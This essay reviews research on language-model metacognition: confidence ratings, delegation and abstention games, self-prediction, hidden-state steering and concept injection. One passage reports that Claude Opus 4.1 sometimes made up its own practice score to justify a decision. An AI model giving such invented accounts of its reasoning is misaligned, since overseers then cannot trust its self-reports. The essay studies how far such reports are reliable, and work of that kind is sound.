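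Stated ratings may reflect more than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that they draw on an internal state, stored just after the model answers, that explains additional variation in the ratings. The paper describes this as consistent with a second-order account, in which the model evaluates its own answer. In Kumaran's experiments, however, the part of the rating that token probabilities did not explain hardly tracked correctness. That part may represent the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which would be a state of the model, but comparing ratings with the answer key cannot confirm this. It also cannot show privileged access, which requires comparing the model's predictions about itself with those of an outside observer.

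## Testing self-knowledge through choices instead of statements

A confidence rating is a self-report, so a model can learn from human text which ratings sound right for which questions. Animals can't give ratings, so psychologists who study them design tasks in which an animal gets more reward if it acts on its own uncertainty. Researchers have adapted these tasks for language models so that they can score a model's choices instead of its statements about itself.

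### Monkeys that could decline a test

The best-known example comes from Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out of a set. On some trials it could decline the test before the set appeared and receive a less preferred food than the one for a correct choice. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an Arctic fox, reports that the monkeys' accuracy fell as the wait grew longer and that they declined tests after long waits. When they could decline, they stayed accurate even after long waits.

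That last result matters most. A monkey might learn that it often fails after long waits and decline the test whenever the wait is long, much as a language model might hedge whenever a treaty is obscure. Such a monkey would do no better on the long-wait tests it accepted than on those it had to take.

Comparing accuracy on chosen and compulsory tests only works if the tests are equally difficult. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys were more accurate overall on tests they chose to take than on compulsory ones, but avoiding the harder type of trial would have had the same effect. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys in later experiments also tended to decline tests when they had seen no picture to remember. A rule of declining after long waits cannot explain that, though the monkeys could have used the missing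 picture itself as a cue.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that none of this requires metacognition. Beliefs and desires come in degrees, he argues, and a weak belief moves an animal to act less than a strong one does. Suppose a monkey has a faint memory of a parrot. Taking the test is worthwhile if

p × V > v

where p is how strongly the monkey expects the parrot to bring food, V is the value of the better food and v is the value of the lesser one. If V is 10 and v is 6, the monkey should decline whenever p is below 0.6. A faint memory produces a low p directly, so the monkey needs only to have a faint memory, and does not have to represent the fact that its memory is faint.

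To explain how animals handle close choices, Carruthers added a mechanism that keeps an animal from acting when two plans are nearly equal in strength and prompts it to look for more information. Critics replied that a mechanism already counts as metacognition if it assesses whether the animal's other processes can produce a correct response, so the dispute is partly about how to define metacognition.

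The objection applies to language models choosing whether to answer or decline, because both options are candidates for the same next token. When no answer has a high score, the model may decline only because the token for declining scores highest, without having monitored anything.

### Handing the question to a partner

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, based two games on the animal tests. In the Delegate Game, the model first takes an ordinary test, which records which questions it gets right. It then sees a prompt with 50 other questions from the same source, its own answers to them, and whether a simulated teammate got each one right. For each question in the game, the model either answers or hands the question to the teammate. The stated goal is to maximise the number of questions the team gets right, so the model should answer whenever its own chance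 of being right exceeds the teammate's accuracy.

Ackerman tested models from six companies, released between February 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 in its non-thinking mode and Grok 3. The tests used 447 science problems and 500 factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

A model that delegates the questions it previously got wrong may only be reacting to visible signs of difficulty. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together after removing what other variables can predict. Depending on the question set, he controlled for topic, human difficulty ratings, question length and the share of characters that were not letters. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

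Many models still tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. But the highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was about 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the tendency on all four question sets.

Whether an answer was correct is a crude stand-in for confidence, because a model can be sure and wrong. Ackerman's more sensitive measure was the entropy of the token probabilities in the first test:

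H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. For the best model, the partial correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5.

A team benefits from good delegation when it outscores the better of its two members. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did so, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science problems and 8.6 on the short-answer factual questions. One reason the other teams fell short is that models relied on misleading cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation were associated with *better* performance in the first test. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, though they were better than average at those questions. Habit also contributed, as OpenAI's models usually delegated too little and some models hesitated to delegate even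 when the teammate had a perfect record. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks information about its own confidence.

To address the worry about competing tokens, Ackerman also ran a second version of the game in which the model printed only its decision and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The models he selected for this test generally still delegated more when their entropy had been high, although the effect was smaller. This rules out direct competition between the printed options, but Carruthers's explanation is still possible. A model may work out candidate answers internally before it decides, and a weak candidate could make it less inclined to answer.

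### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

The second game, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question from the first test and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, which may or may not be true. The prompt asks for a different answer but does not show the earlier one, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

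Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. The score is

L = (c_wrong − c_neutral) / (1 − c_neutral)

where each c is the proportion of answers that change under that wording. If a model changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% after reading that it was wrong, L would be 0.375. Perfect anticipation would give 1, and the best models managed about half the change they should have made.

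A model could also score above zero by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically, so Ackerman checked for each of these. Random choice would leave accuracy at chance on questions the model had previously got wrong. A model that picked implausible options would rarely switch to its original second choice, and erratic answering would raise its entropy. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all three checks on both multiple-choice sets. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on these experiments, shows that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it switched to its original second choice 73% of the time, compared with a chance rate of one in three.

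Other results fit self-prediction less well. A model that could predict its earlier answer would avoid it regardless of how confident it had been. If it couldn't predict that answer, it would choose at random among the four options and still change its answer 75% of the time. All the models changed their answers less often than that, and they did so more often when their entropy in the first test had been high.

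A simpler process might explain part of this pattern. If the words "your answer was incorrect" slightly lower the leading option's score, the model will switch to the runner-up when the two scores are close and otherwise keep its answer, without needing to separately predict its earlier answer. But this process doesn't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had lower entropy in the game than in the first test, because lowering the leading option's score should usually raise entropy.

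Ackerman concludes that recent models have some metacognitive ability, but that it is limited in resolution, depends on context and seems to differ in kind from human metacognition. Different models did well in each game, so he treats judging one's own confidence and anticipating one's own answer as separate skills.

### Changing the confidence and watching the choice

A model's uncertainty could predict its choices because both depend on something else, so Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to change the confidence itself in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They began with 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded two measures of confidence for each answer. "Calibrated confidence" was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match actual accuracy using a separate set of questions. Verbal confidence was a rating on a ten-step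 scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the model gave in a separate pass after seeing its answer.

They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Each rise of 10 percentage points in calibrated confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and at a confidence of 77% it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Calibrated confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any of the measured features of its meaning and wording. Still, most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained (confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of .106, where 1 is a perfect fit).

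Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only a little. It was right on 63.7% of all questions when it had to answer, and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy at about 63.7%.

The intervention required access to hidden states, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they measured the margin between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. They took 25 correctly answered questions with a wide margin and 25 with a narrow one, averaged the hidden states in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. On 500 other questions, pushing the hidden states towards high confidence lowered the abstention rate from about 28% to 7.0%, while pushing them the other way raised it to 66.5%.

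This direction in the hidden states clearly affects the choice, but it is less certain that it represents confidence. The margin used to find it includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction probably also captures a general readiness to abstain, whatever its source. The researchers' analysis of how the steering worked has the same problem. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, but the model picks the option with the highest probability, so this shift is almost the same thing as the change in choice. A direction taken from the first round, when the model could not abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

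In the last part of the study, the prompt told the model to abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T₅₀ = 1.80 C − 97.6

where C is its calibrated confidence in percent. A perfectly obedient and calibrated model would have T₅₀ = C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the stated threshold was only 46%. It used both the instruction and its confidence, but was much more cautious than the instruction required. Gemma hardly abstained at all with the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

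In all four models, verbal and calibrated confidence each helped predict abstention even when the other was known, although verbal confidence was the poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. In Gemma, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Neither measure added much to what the hidden state already explained, so Kumaran and colleagues describe both as partial readouts of a richer internal signal. The result for verbal confidence is more informative because the rating came from a separate pass, whereas the model computes the token probabilities behind calibrated confidence from its hidden states at that same position. The researchers consider their findings consistent with a second-order representation of confidence, but do not claim to have established one.

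Their conclusions required different levels of access:

| Finding | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| A higher stated threshold makes the model abstain more | Text |
| Verbal confidence predicts abstention | Text |
| Each confidence measure predicts abstention beyond the other | Token probabilities |
| Both measures draw on a richer internal signal | Reading hidden states |
| Changing that signal changes the abstention rate | Altering hidden states |

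The threshold experiment is also causal, and anyone with access to the text could run it. But it changes only the rule for using confidence. Any graded estimate could produce the same result, including an estimate of how obscure the question is.

### What a choice adds to a rating

Ackerman compared the two methods by also asking models how confident they were about the same questions. Compared with their delegation decisions, the models' stated confidence generally followed visible signs of difficulty more closely and, in most cases, followed the entropy of their answers less closely. Choices therefore seem to carry information about a model's uncertainty that is harder to find in its ratings.

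The design of the choice also matters. In another game, models gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and could pass. If passing doesn't change the score, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Models' decisions in this game followed their estimates of what educated people would know more closely than their decisions in the Delegate Game did. Ackerman included a teammate in the Delegate Game so that the teammate's record would give the model a different picture of difficulty from the one it had learned in training.

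Scoring only the choice also avoids some confabulation. When the prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 explained its decisions by comparing its own practice score with its teammate's. It gave its own score as 22% in one reply and 64% in others. Ackerman notes that the model sometimes invented this figure, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make.

But a choice is still text, and the payoff in these games is only described in the prompt, whereas Hampton's monkeys received food. A model that has learned to sound modest can delegate for the same reason that it gives a low rating. A single choice is also less informative than a rating, since it shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below some threshold, and training may have moved that threshold. An evaluator could recover a scale by repeating the question with teammates of different accuracy and noting the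 accuracy at which the model starts to delegate.

Cues in the question remain the main rival explanation. Statistical controls remove only the features that researchers measure, and the measures can be poor. The wording and topic measures used by Kumaran and colleagues kept only 23% of the variation in a standard numerical summary of the questions, and their Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions. Their probe provides better evidence against this explanation. At the last token of the question, before the options appeared, it could predict almost nothing about either kind of confidence. If an obscure topic had set the model's confidence, the probe should probably have detected some trace of it there. The cue could still be in the options, such as whether the names look familiar.

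### Models trained to abstain

If developers train a model to decline questions it would get wrong, a good score becomes harder to interpret. As with training on self-reports, the model might learn to monitor its recall or just learn which topics to avoid. Either way, it would make the same choices on questions similar to those in training. The test would still show whether the model abstains at the right times, which may be all a user needs, but it would provide little evidence of how the model decides when to abstain.

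Ackerman admits that some models may have learned in training which types of question they are good or bad at. He thinks this is unlikely to explain everything, because models from several companies succeeded on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for. Training can also hide an ability. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, too few to show whether its choices followed its confidence.

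Animal researchers face the same problem, since their subjects learn the task through rewards. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011) used generalization tests, which change the conditions to see whether monkeys still decline when their memory is weak. An evaluator can go further with a language model by changing what it knows. Suppose a model delegates questions about the dates of twenty obscure treaties. The evaluator could fine-tune it on texts that give the dates of ten treaties and on equally long texts about the other ten that omit them. All twenty would then be equally familiar, and a model that used its own recall would stop delegating questions about the ten dates it had learned but still delegate the rest.

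## Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer could

In the proposed treaty experiment, an observer who knew which texts went into the fine-tuning could predict, without looking inside the model, which questions it would stop delegating. But a claim of introspection implies that the model has a source of information about itself that the observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behaviour.

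### Two conditions

Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that cues in the input must not be enough to produce the model's report. The second is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a second-order representation, such as a state with the content "my answer was a guess".

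They argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a language model does involves hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive gets the label from its hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. They compare this to computer programs, which all use the values in their memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

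Suppose a researcher sometimes adds a vector to a model's hidden state, and the model has to report whether this has happened. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of the hidden state, which is its length as a vector, exceeds a threshold. If the added vector v is at right angles to the hidden state h, the new norm is

‖h + v‖ = √(‖h‖² + ‖v‖²)

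If, for illustration, h has length 50 and v has length 30, the norm rises from 50 to about 58. If unaltered states always have a norm near 50, a rule that flags any norm above 55 is always right, and it responds to an internal quantity that doesn't appear in the text. But the rule works like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms, and describing it as a monitor of the model's own states adds nothing to the explanation.

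A real monitor would give the same reports on these trials, so accuracy cannot distinguish it from the rule. The researcher could learn more by separating the alteration from the cue. The rule would miss an altered state that had been shrunk back to a length of 50, and it would wrongly flag an ordinary prompt that happened to produce a long hidden state. A more elaborate rule might pass these trials too, and Singh and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive criterion. They suggest that a state about the model's own processing should respond to several kinds of abnormality and affect other behaviour, such as hedging.

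How much the second condition matters depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who only wants to detect tampering could rely on the threshold rule, but passing that rule would not show that the model is aware of its own states. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people's. The argument by Singh and colleagues applies only to the stronger view that introspection is a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. Most experiments so far concern privileged access, which is easier to test.

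### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about its own behavior with an outsider's. They first gave the model an ordinary task, such as adding a country to the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and recorded its answer, "Togo". In a separate conversation, they asked what the second character of its response to that task would be, to which the correct reply is "o". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just do the task.

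Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets not used in the fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to be predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
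|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

If one of the two models were simply a better predictor, it would have been more accurate in both comparisons. More data would probably not have helped GPT-4o predict Llama, since its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

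Self-prediction training also improved models' predictions about answers they would give less often. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked to predict the second character of its answer, a perfectly calibrated model would say "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely reply, so they gave no direct information about these proportions. On lists of animals, Llama's average deviation from the true proportions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after self-prediction training, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

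In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training contained no questions about the model's behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorised facts about itself in the first round should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

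This ability is limited. When the answer was long, models did no better than always guessing the most common reply, for example when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. The 2024 version of *Looking Inward* also reports a test of whether models could predict that they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself in 74.5% of cases, while GPT-4o was right about Llama in 76.5%. Training models to predict themselves did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one that closely resembled the training task.

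Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model may first compute "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain the models' trouble with stories, since a model can hardly compose a whole story before writing its first word. On Singh and colleagues' analysis, self-simulation provides privileged access but requires nothing second-order, because the model extracts the letter from an ordinary computation about mountains without having to represent that computation as its own.

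Song, Hu and Mahowald raise a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model may predict itself better than another model can because the two had different training data, not because it introspects. For example, Llama's choice of country depends on associations that GPT-4o may lack. A close relative of Llama with the same associations might predict Llama just as well, even without access to Llama's current state. The fairest comparison is therefore with the most similar model available, but GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies.

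Song, Hu and Mahowald studied models without special training in self-prediction. Linguists have long treated people's judgements of whether a sentence sounds acceptable as evidence of rules that the speaker may be unable to state. A language model has comparable implicit knowledge in the probabilities it gives to sentences. If it can introspect on this knowledge, its stated judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match a similar model's. Song and colleagues conclude that models fail to introspect in this domain. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out that the failures were in smaller models, so they do not contradict Binder and colleagues' result for larger, fine-tuned ones.

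### The thermometer objection

Some disagreements about the evidence are about how to define introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lightweight definition: a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the description. In the paper's main example, a model writes a short sentence about elephants and then judges whether its sampling temperature is high or low. One Gemini model running at a high temperature guessed correctly, citing its "somewhat whimsical opening clause."

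Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with a story about a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the reading. The person correctly concludes that they have a fever. A causal process links the fever to the report, so the lightweight definition counts this as introspection, although anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if its own process is more reliable than every process of equal or lower computational cost that a third party could use:

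R(own process) > R(P), for every outside process P with cost(P) ≤ cost(own process)

Here R stands for reliability. They care about this comparison because a self-report that is no better than an outside evaluator's judgement does not save anyone the trouble of using that evaluator.

The software applies temperature only after the model has computed its scores, but the model could in principle still detect it, because words to which the model gave a low probability appear more often at a high temperature. A reader who has only the text does not know those probabilities, so a model that used them would have an advantage over the reader.

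Song and colleagues found no such advantage. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a clearly low or clearly high temperature. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than about other models', and did no better than chance on either.

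In the second study, self-reports and outside judgements were all at chance, so it does not show how they compare on a task where at least one of them does better. The first study is more informative because it identifies the cue the models relied on. Both studies concern a single setting that a model has little reason to track.

Read strictly, the compute criterion also means that the kind of self-prediction tested in *Looking Inward* isn't introspection. A third party who wants to know the second character of Llama's answer can run Llama on the prompt and look, which should take about as much compute as asking Llama to predict itself. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues as having found evidence of privileged self-access. Whether that is right depends on whether the third party may run the model or only study records of its past behavior.

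### Labels taken from hidden states

Other researchers have tried to ask about hidden states more directly. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea of neurofeedback, in which people see a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it. Their material was a set of first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts. For each sentence x, they averaged the model's hidden states to get h(x) and calculated a score along a chosen direction w:

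s(x) = w · h(x)

Sentences with high scores received one label, and sentences with low scores received another. The prompt contained a series of labeled sentences, followed by a new one for the model to label.

Llama 3.1 8B got better at this as the number of examples grew. It did best when w was the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It also did fairly well with principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and better with the first few than with later ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor some of their internal activity, within a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full space of hidden states.

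The weakness of this task is that the text x completely determines the hidden states h(x) when the parameters are fixed, unless someone alters the states directly. A label based on hidden states is therefore also a label of the text. A model that sees examples sorted along the moral direction could simply notice that one group describes bad behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes the same criticism. For states that nobody has altered, the input always determines the answer, so privileged access has to mean that nobody could work out the answer from the input by a simpler route.

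Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers using only the model's input embeddings, which represent each word separately before the first layer combines them. The classifiers predicted labels based on the first principal component at least as well as the model did, and results for other components were similar.

For the moral direction, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral and immoral labels before fitting w. This produced an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, which a model with access to them could still report in principle. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues could answer that their theory predicts this, since they claim that models can monitor only some directions, and do better with those that have a clear meaning or account for much of the variation. The shuffled test is therefore less decisive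 than the word-based classifiers, which show that the task can be solved without access to hidden states, though not how the model solved it.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used a similar design for competing beliefs in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). A prompt might state that George Auriol worked in London and then ask where he worked, when the model has learned that it was Paris. To measure how strongly each answer figures in the computation, they copied individual hidden states into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the text that followed mentioned the answer. The belief dominance of an answer b is the share of hidden states for which it did:

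BD(b) = (1 / nL) Σᵢ Σ_ℓ ψ(h_iℓ, b)

Here n is the number of generation steps, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if b appears and 0 otherwise. They sorted these scores into three groups and asked the model to use 30 labelled examples to predict each score's group. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a classifier that saw only two names, such as "George Auriol" and "London", with no indication that the prompt contained a false statement.

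| Accuracy | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, answer in prompt | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, answer in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | .46 | .54 | .48 | .42 |
| Classifier with two names | .50 | .55 | .57 | .50 |

The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from 450 examples, so it doesn't show that the classifier learns faster than the model. But it does show how well the answer can be predicted from the names. Singh and colleagues suspect that the useful cue is how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names better and are harder to persuade that those facts are wrong. A model could use the same cue, in which case its success would be little evidence that it can detect a conflict between its own beliefs.

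Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer into the model, which shifted its predictions towards that answer. But disturbing the model's representation of one name would have the same effect if the model was estimating belief dominance from the names.

### Weights that nobody could guess

Cues in the input are much less of a problem if the researchers choose the right answer at random. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a weight w at random between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

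Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the option's normalised value on attribute i. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help.

The researchers then estimated from new choices which weights each model was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them. The stated and estimated weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not been fine-tuned, answers to the same questions correlated with those weights at only .10 and −.01. The prompt therefore did not reveal the weights, and the fine-tuned models could not have inferred them from their own choices, because the conversation contained none.

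Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75. It also raised the correlation for characters for whom the models had learned no artificial preferences, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model. This is some evidence for Perez and Long's hope that training on checkable self-reports carries over to other self-reports, although all of these reports concerned the same kind of decision.

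Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might also have taught a model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which it could later recall like any other fact. Anyone who can collect enough choices can also estimate the weights, as the researchers did, so the weights are hidden only from an observer limited to one conversation.

Their data might also allow a test of whether a model's reports follow the weights it actually learned or only the intended weights used to generate its training examples. The two differ somewhat because the models did not learn the intended weights perfectly (the correlations were .84 and .87). Reports that followed these differences would contain something specific to the model, whereas a careful reader of the training examples could have written reports that followed only the intended weights.

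### An outsider to beat

The control that all these studies need is an outside predictor with the same input, a record of the model's past behaviour and as much training as the model had. The result to report is then

advantage = accuracy of self-report − accuracy of the best outside predictor

A classifier that sees only the input requires the fewest resources of these predictors, and it would have exposed the problem with the labels taken from hidden states. A second language model can also learn general rules from the first model's record, and a closely related model shares many of the first model's associations. Even a clear advantage over all three is provisional, because a better outside predictor may exist.

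Researchers still often leave this comparison out. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) acknowledges that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without fine-tuning. It describes the missing experiment as training a different model to predict the first model's responses.

The same comparison works for confidence. According to the 2024 version of *Looking Inward*, Kadavath and colleagues tried it with models of the GPT-3 generation and got mixed but generally positive results. For the treaty questions, an evaluator could train a second model on thousands of questions labeled by whether the first model answered them correctly. Both models would then predict which questions about new treaties the first model would get wrong. If the second model predicted these errors just as well, a user would learn nothing from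 the first model's "I am not sure about this" that could not be predicted from its record of right and wrong answers.

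## Checking self-reports against states planted by experimenters

An outside predictor can match a model's self-report only if the input or the model's past behaviour reveals the answer. Researchers can prevent this by changing the model's hidden states directly, without changing the text. Because they know what they changed, they can also check whether the model's report is correct. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic uses such a test, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

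### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is bread. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the hidden state at one layer, at the last token before the reply. The same prompt with many other words gives an average hidden state. Subtracting this average leaves a vector for whatever is specific to bread:

v = h_bread − average of h over other words

In a new conversation, the prompt explains that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, the software changes the hidden state at the chosen layer for every token:

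h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. On control trials, the software injects nothing. The prompt is the same with or without the injection, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the injection.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
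- Internality: the state does not influence the description through the model's own earlier text. A model that has just written three sentences about bread could infer that something is pushing it towards bread, but so could any reader.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered a fact about its state, such as the presence of an unexpected thought, and does not merely turn the state into words.

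Concept injection tests accuracy and grounding directly. For internality, Lindsey accepts a reply only if the model claims to detect a thought before naming the concept. He does not claim to have demonstrated metacognitive representation, and his evidence for it is indirect. An urge to say "bread" could explain why a model says "bread" when asked what it is thinking about, but it less easily explains why the model answers yes when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

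The best results came from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. When he injected a thought about two thirds of the way through the layers, they detected it and named it correctly on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials, none of the commercially released models claimed to detect anything.

These figures give both rates needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, including the rate of reports when the state is absent, which is hard to obtain for ordinary self-reports. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the model reports an injection in 20% of the trials that contain one, such a report has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.20 / 0.03, or nearly 7. A denial has a ratio of about 0.8, which lowers a 50% probability that a state was injected only to about 44%.

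Some failed replies still mentioned the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model began to deny having an injected thought, wrote the word by accident, and only then reported one. That reply fails the internality criterion because the model could have inferred the injection from the word it had just written. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" claimed to see a speck of it.

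Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations for the successes. First, the vectors might make the model say yes to anything, so he injected them during unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. Second, the model might claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the concept, so he changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept when it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

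### Noticing a change without identifying it

A model can name an injected concept without monitoring itself. Adding a vector for bread makes words about bread more likely, so once the model has written "the thought is about", it may well continue with "bread". Detecting the injection is harder, because the model's answer has to depend on whether its state fits the rest of the context. A single score that combines detecting and naming doesn't show this difference.

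*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, repeats Lindsey's experiment with large open models and separates detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably name the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the mechanism is content-agnostic, meaning that it registers a change but not what the change is about, and they argue that this is consistent with leading theories in philosophy and psychology. A model that answered "apple" after every injection could still be detecting the injections, even though it would almost never name the right concept.

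Some of Lindsey's results fit this account. He injected the negatives of concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, and at a suitable strength Opus 4.1 detected them about as well as the originals. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no pattern. A version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals sometimes claimed to detect thoughts on control trials, and its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant". "Apple" is probably a stock answer to "what are you thinking about?", much as fabric quality was a stock reason for choosing stockings.

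Lederman and Mahowald also found that models needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the injected concept correctly, and that wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. This may be because the concept gradually affects the text, and the model then infers the concept from what it has written. If so, some correct names would fail the internality criterion even though the earlier detection met it.

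A single reply can therefore contain some claims that deserve much more trust than others. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* quotes Opus 4.1's reply to an injection of "betrayal", which described the thought as sudden and disconnected from the conversation. The experiment supports the model's claim that a thought was present and, in this case, the name it gave the thought. It doesn't support the description of the thought as sudden, which Lindsey warns may be an embellishment encouraged by the prompt.

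### An injected thought or just something odd?

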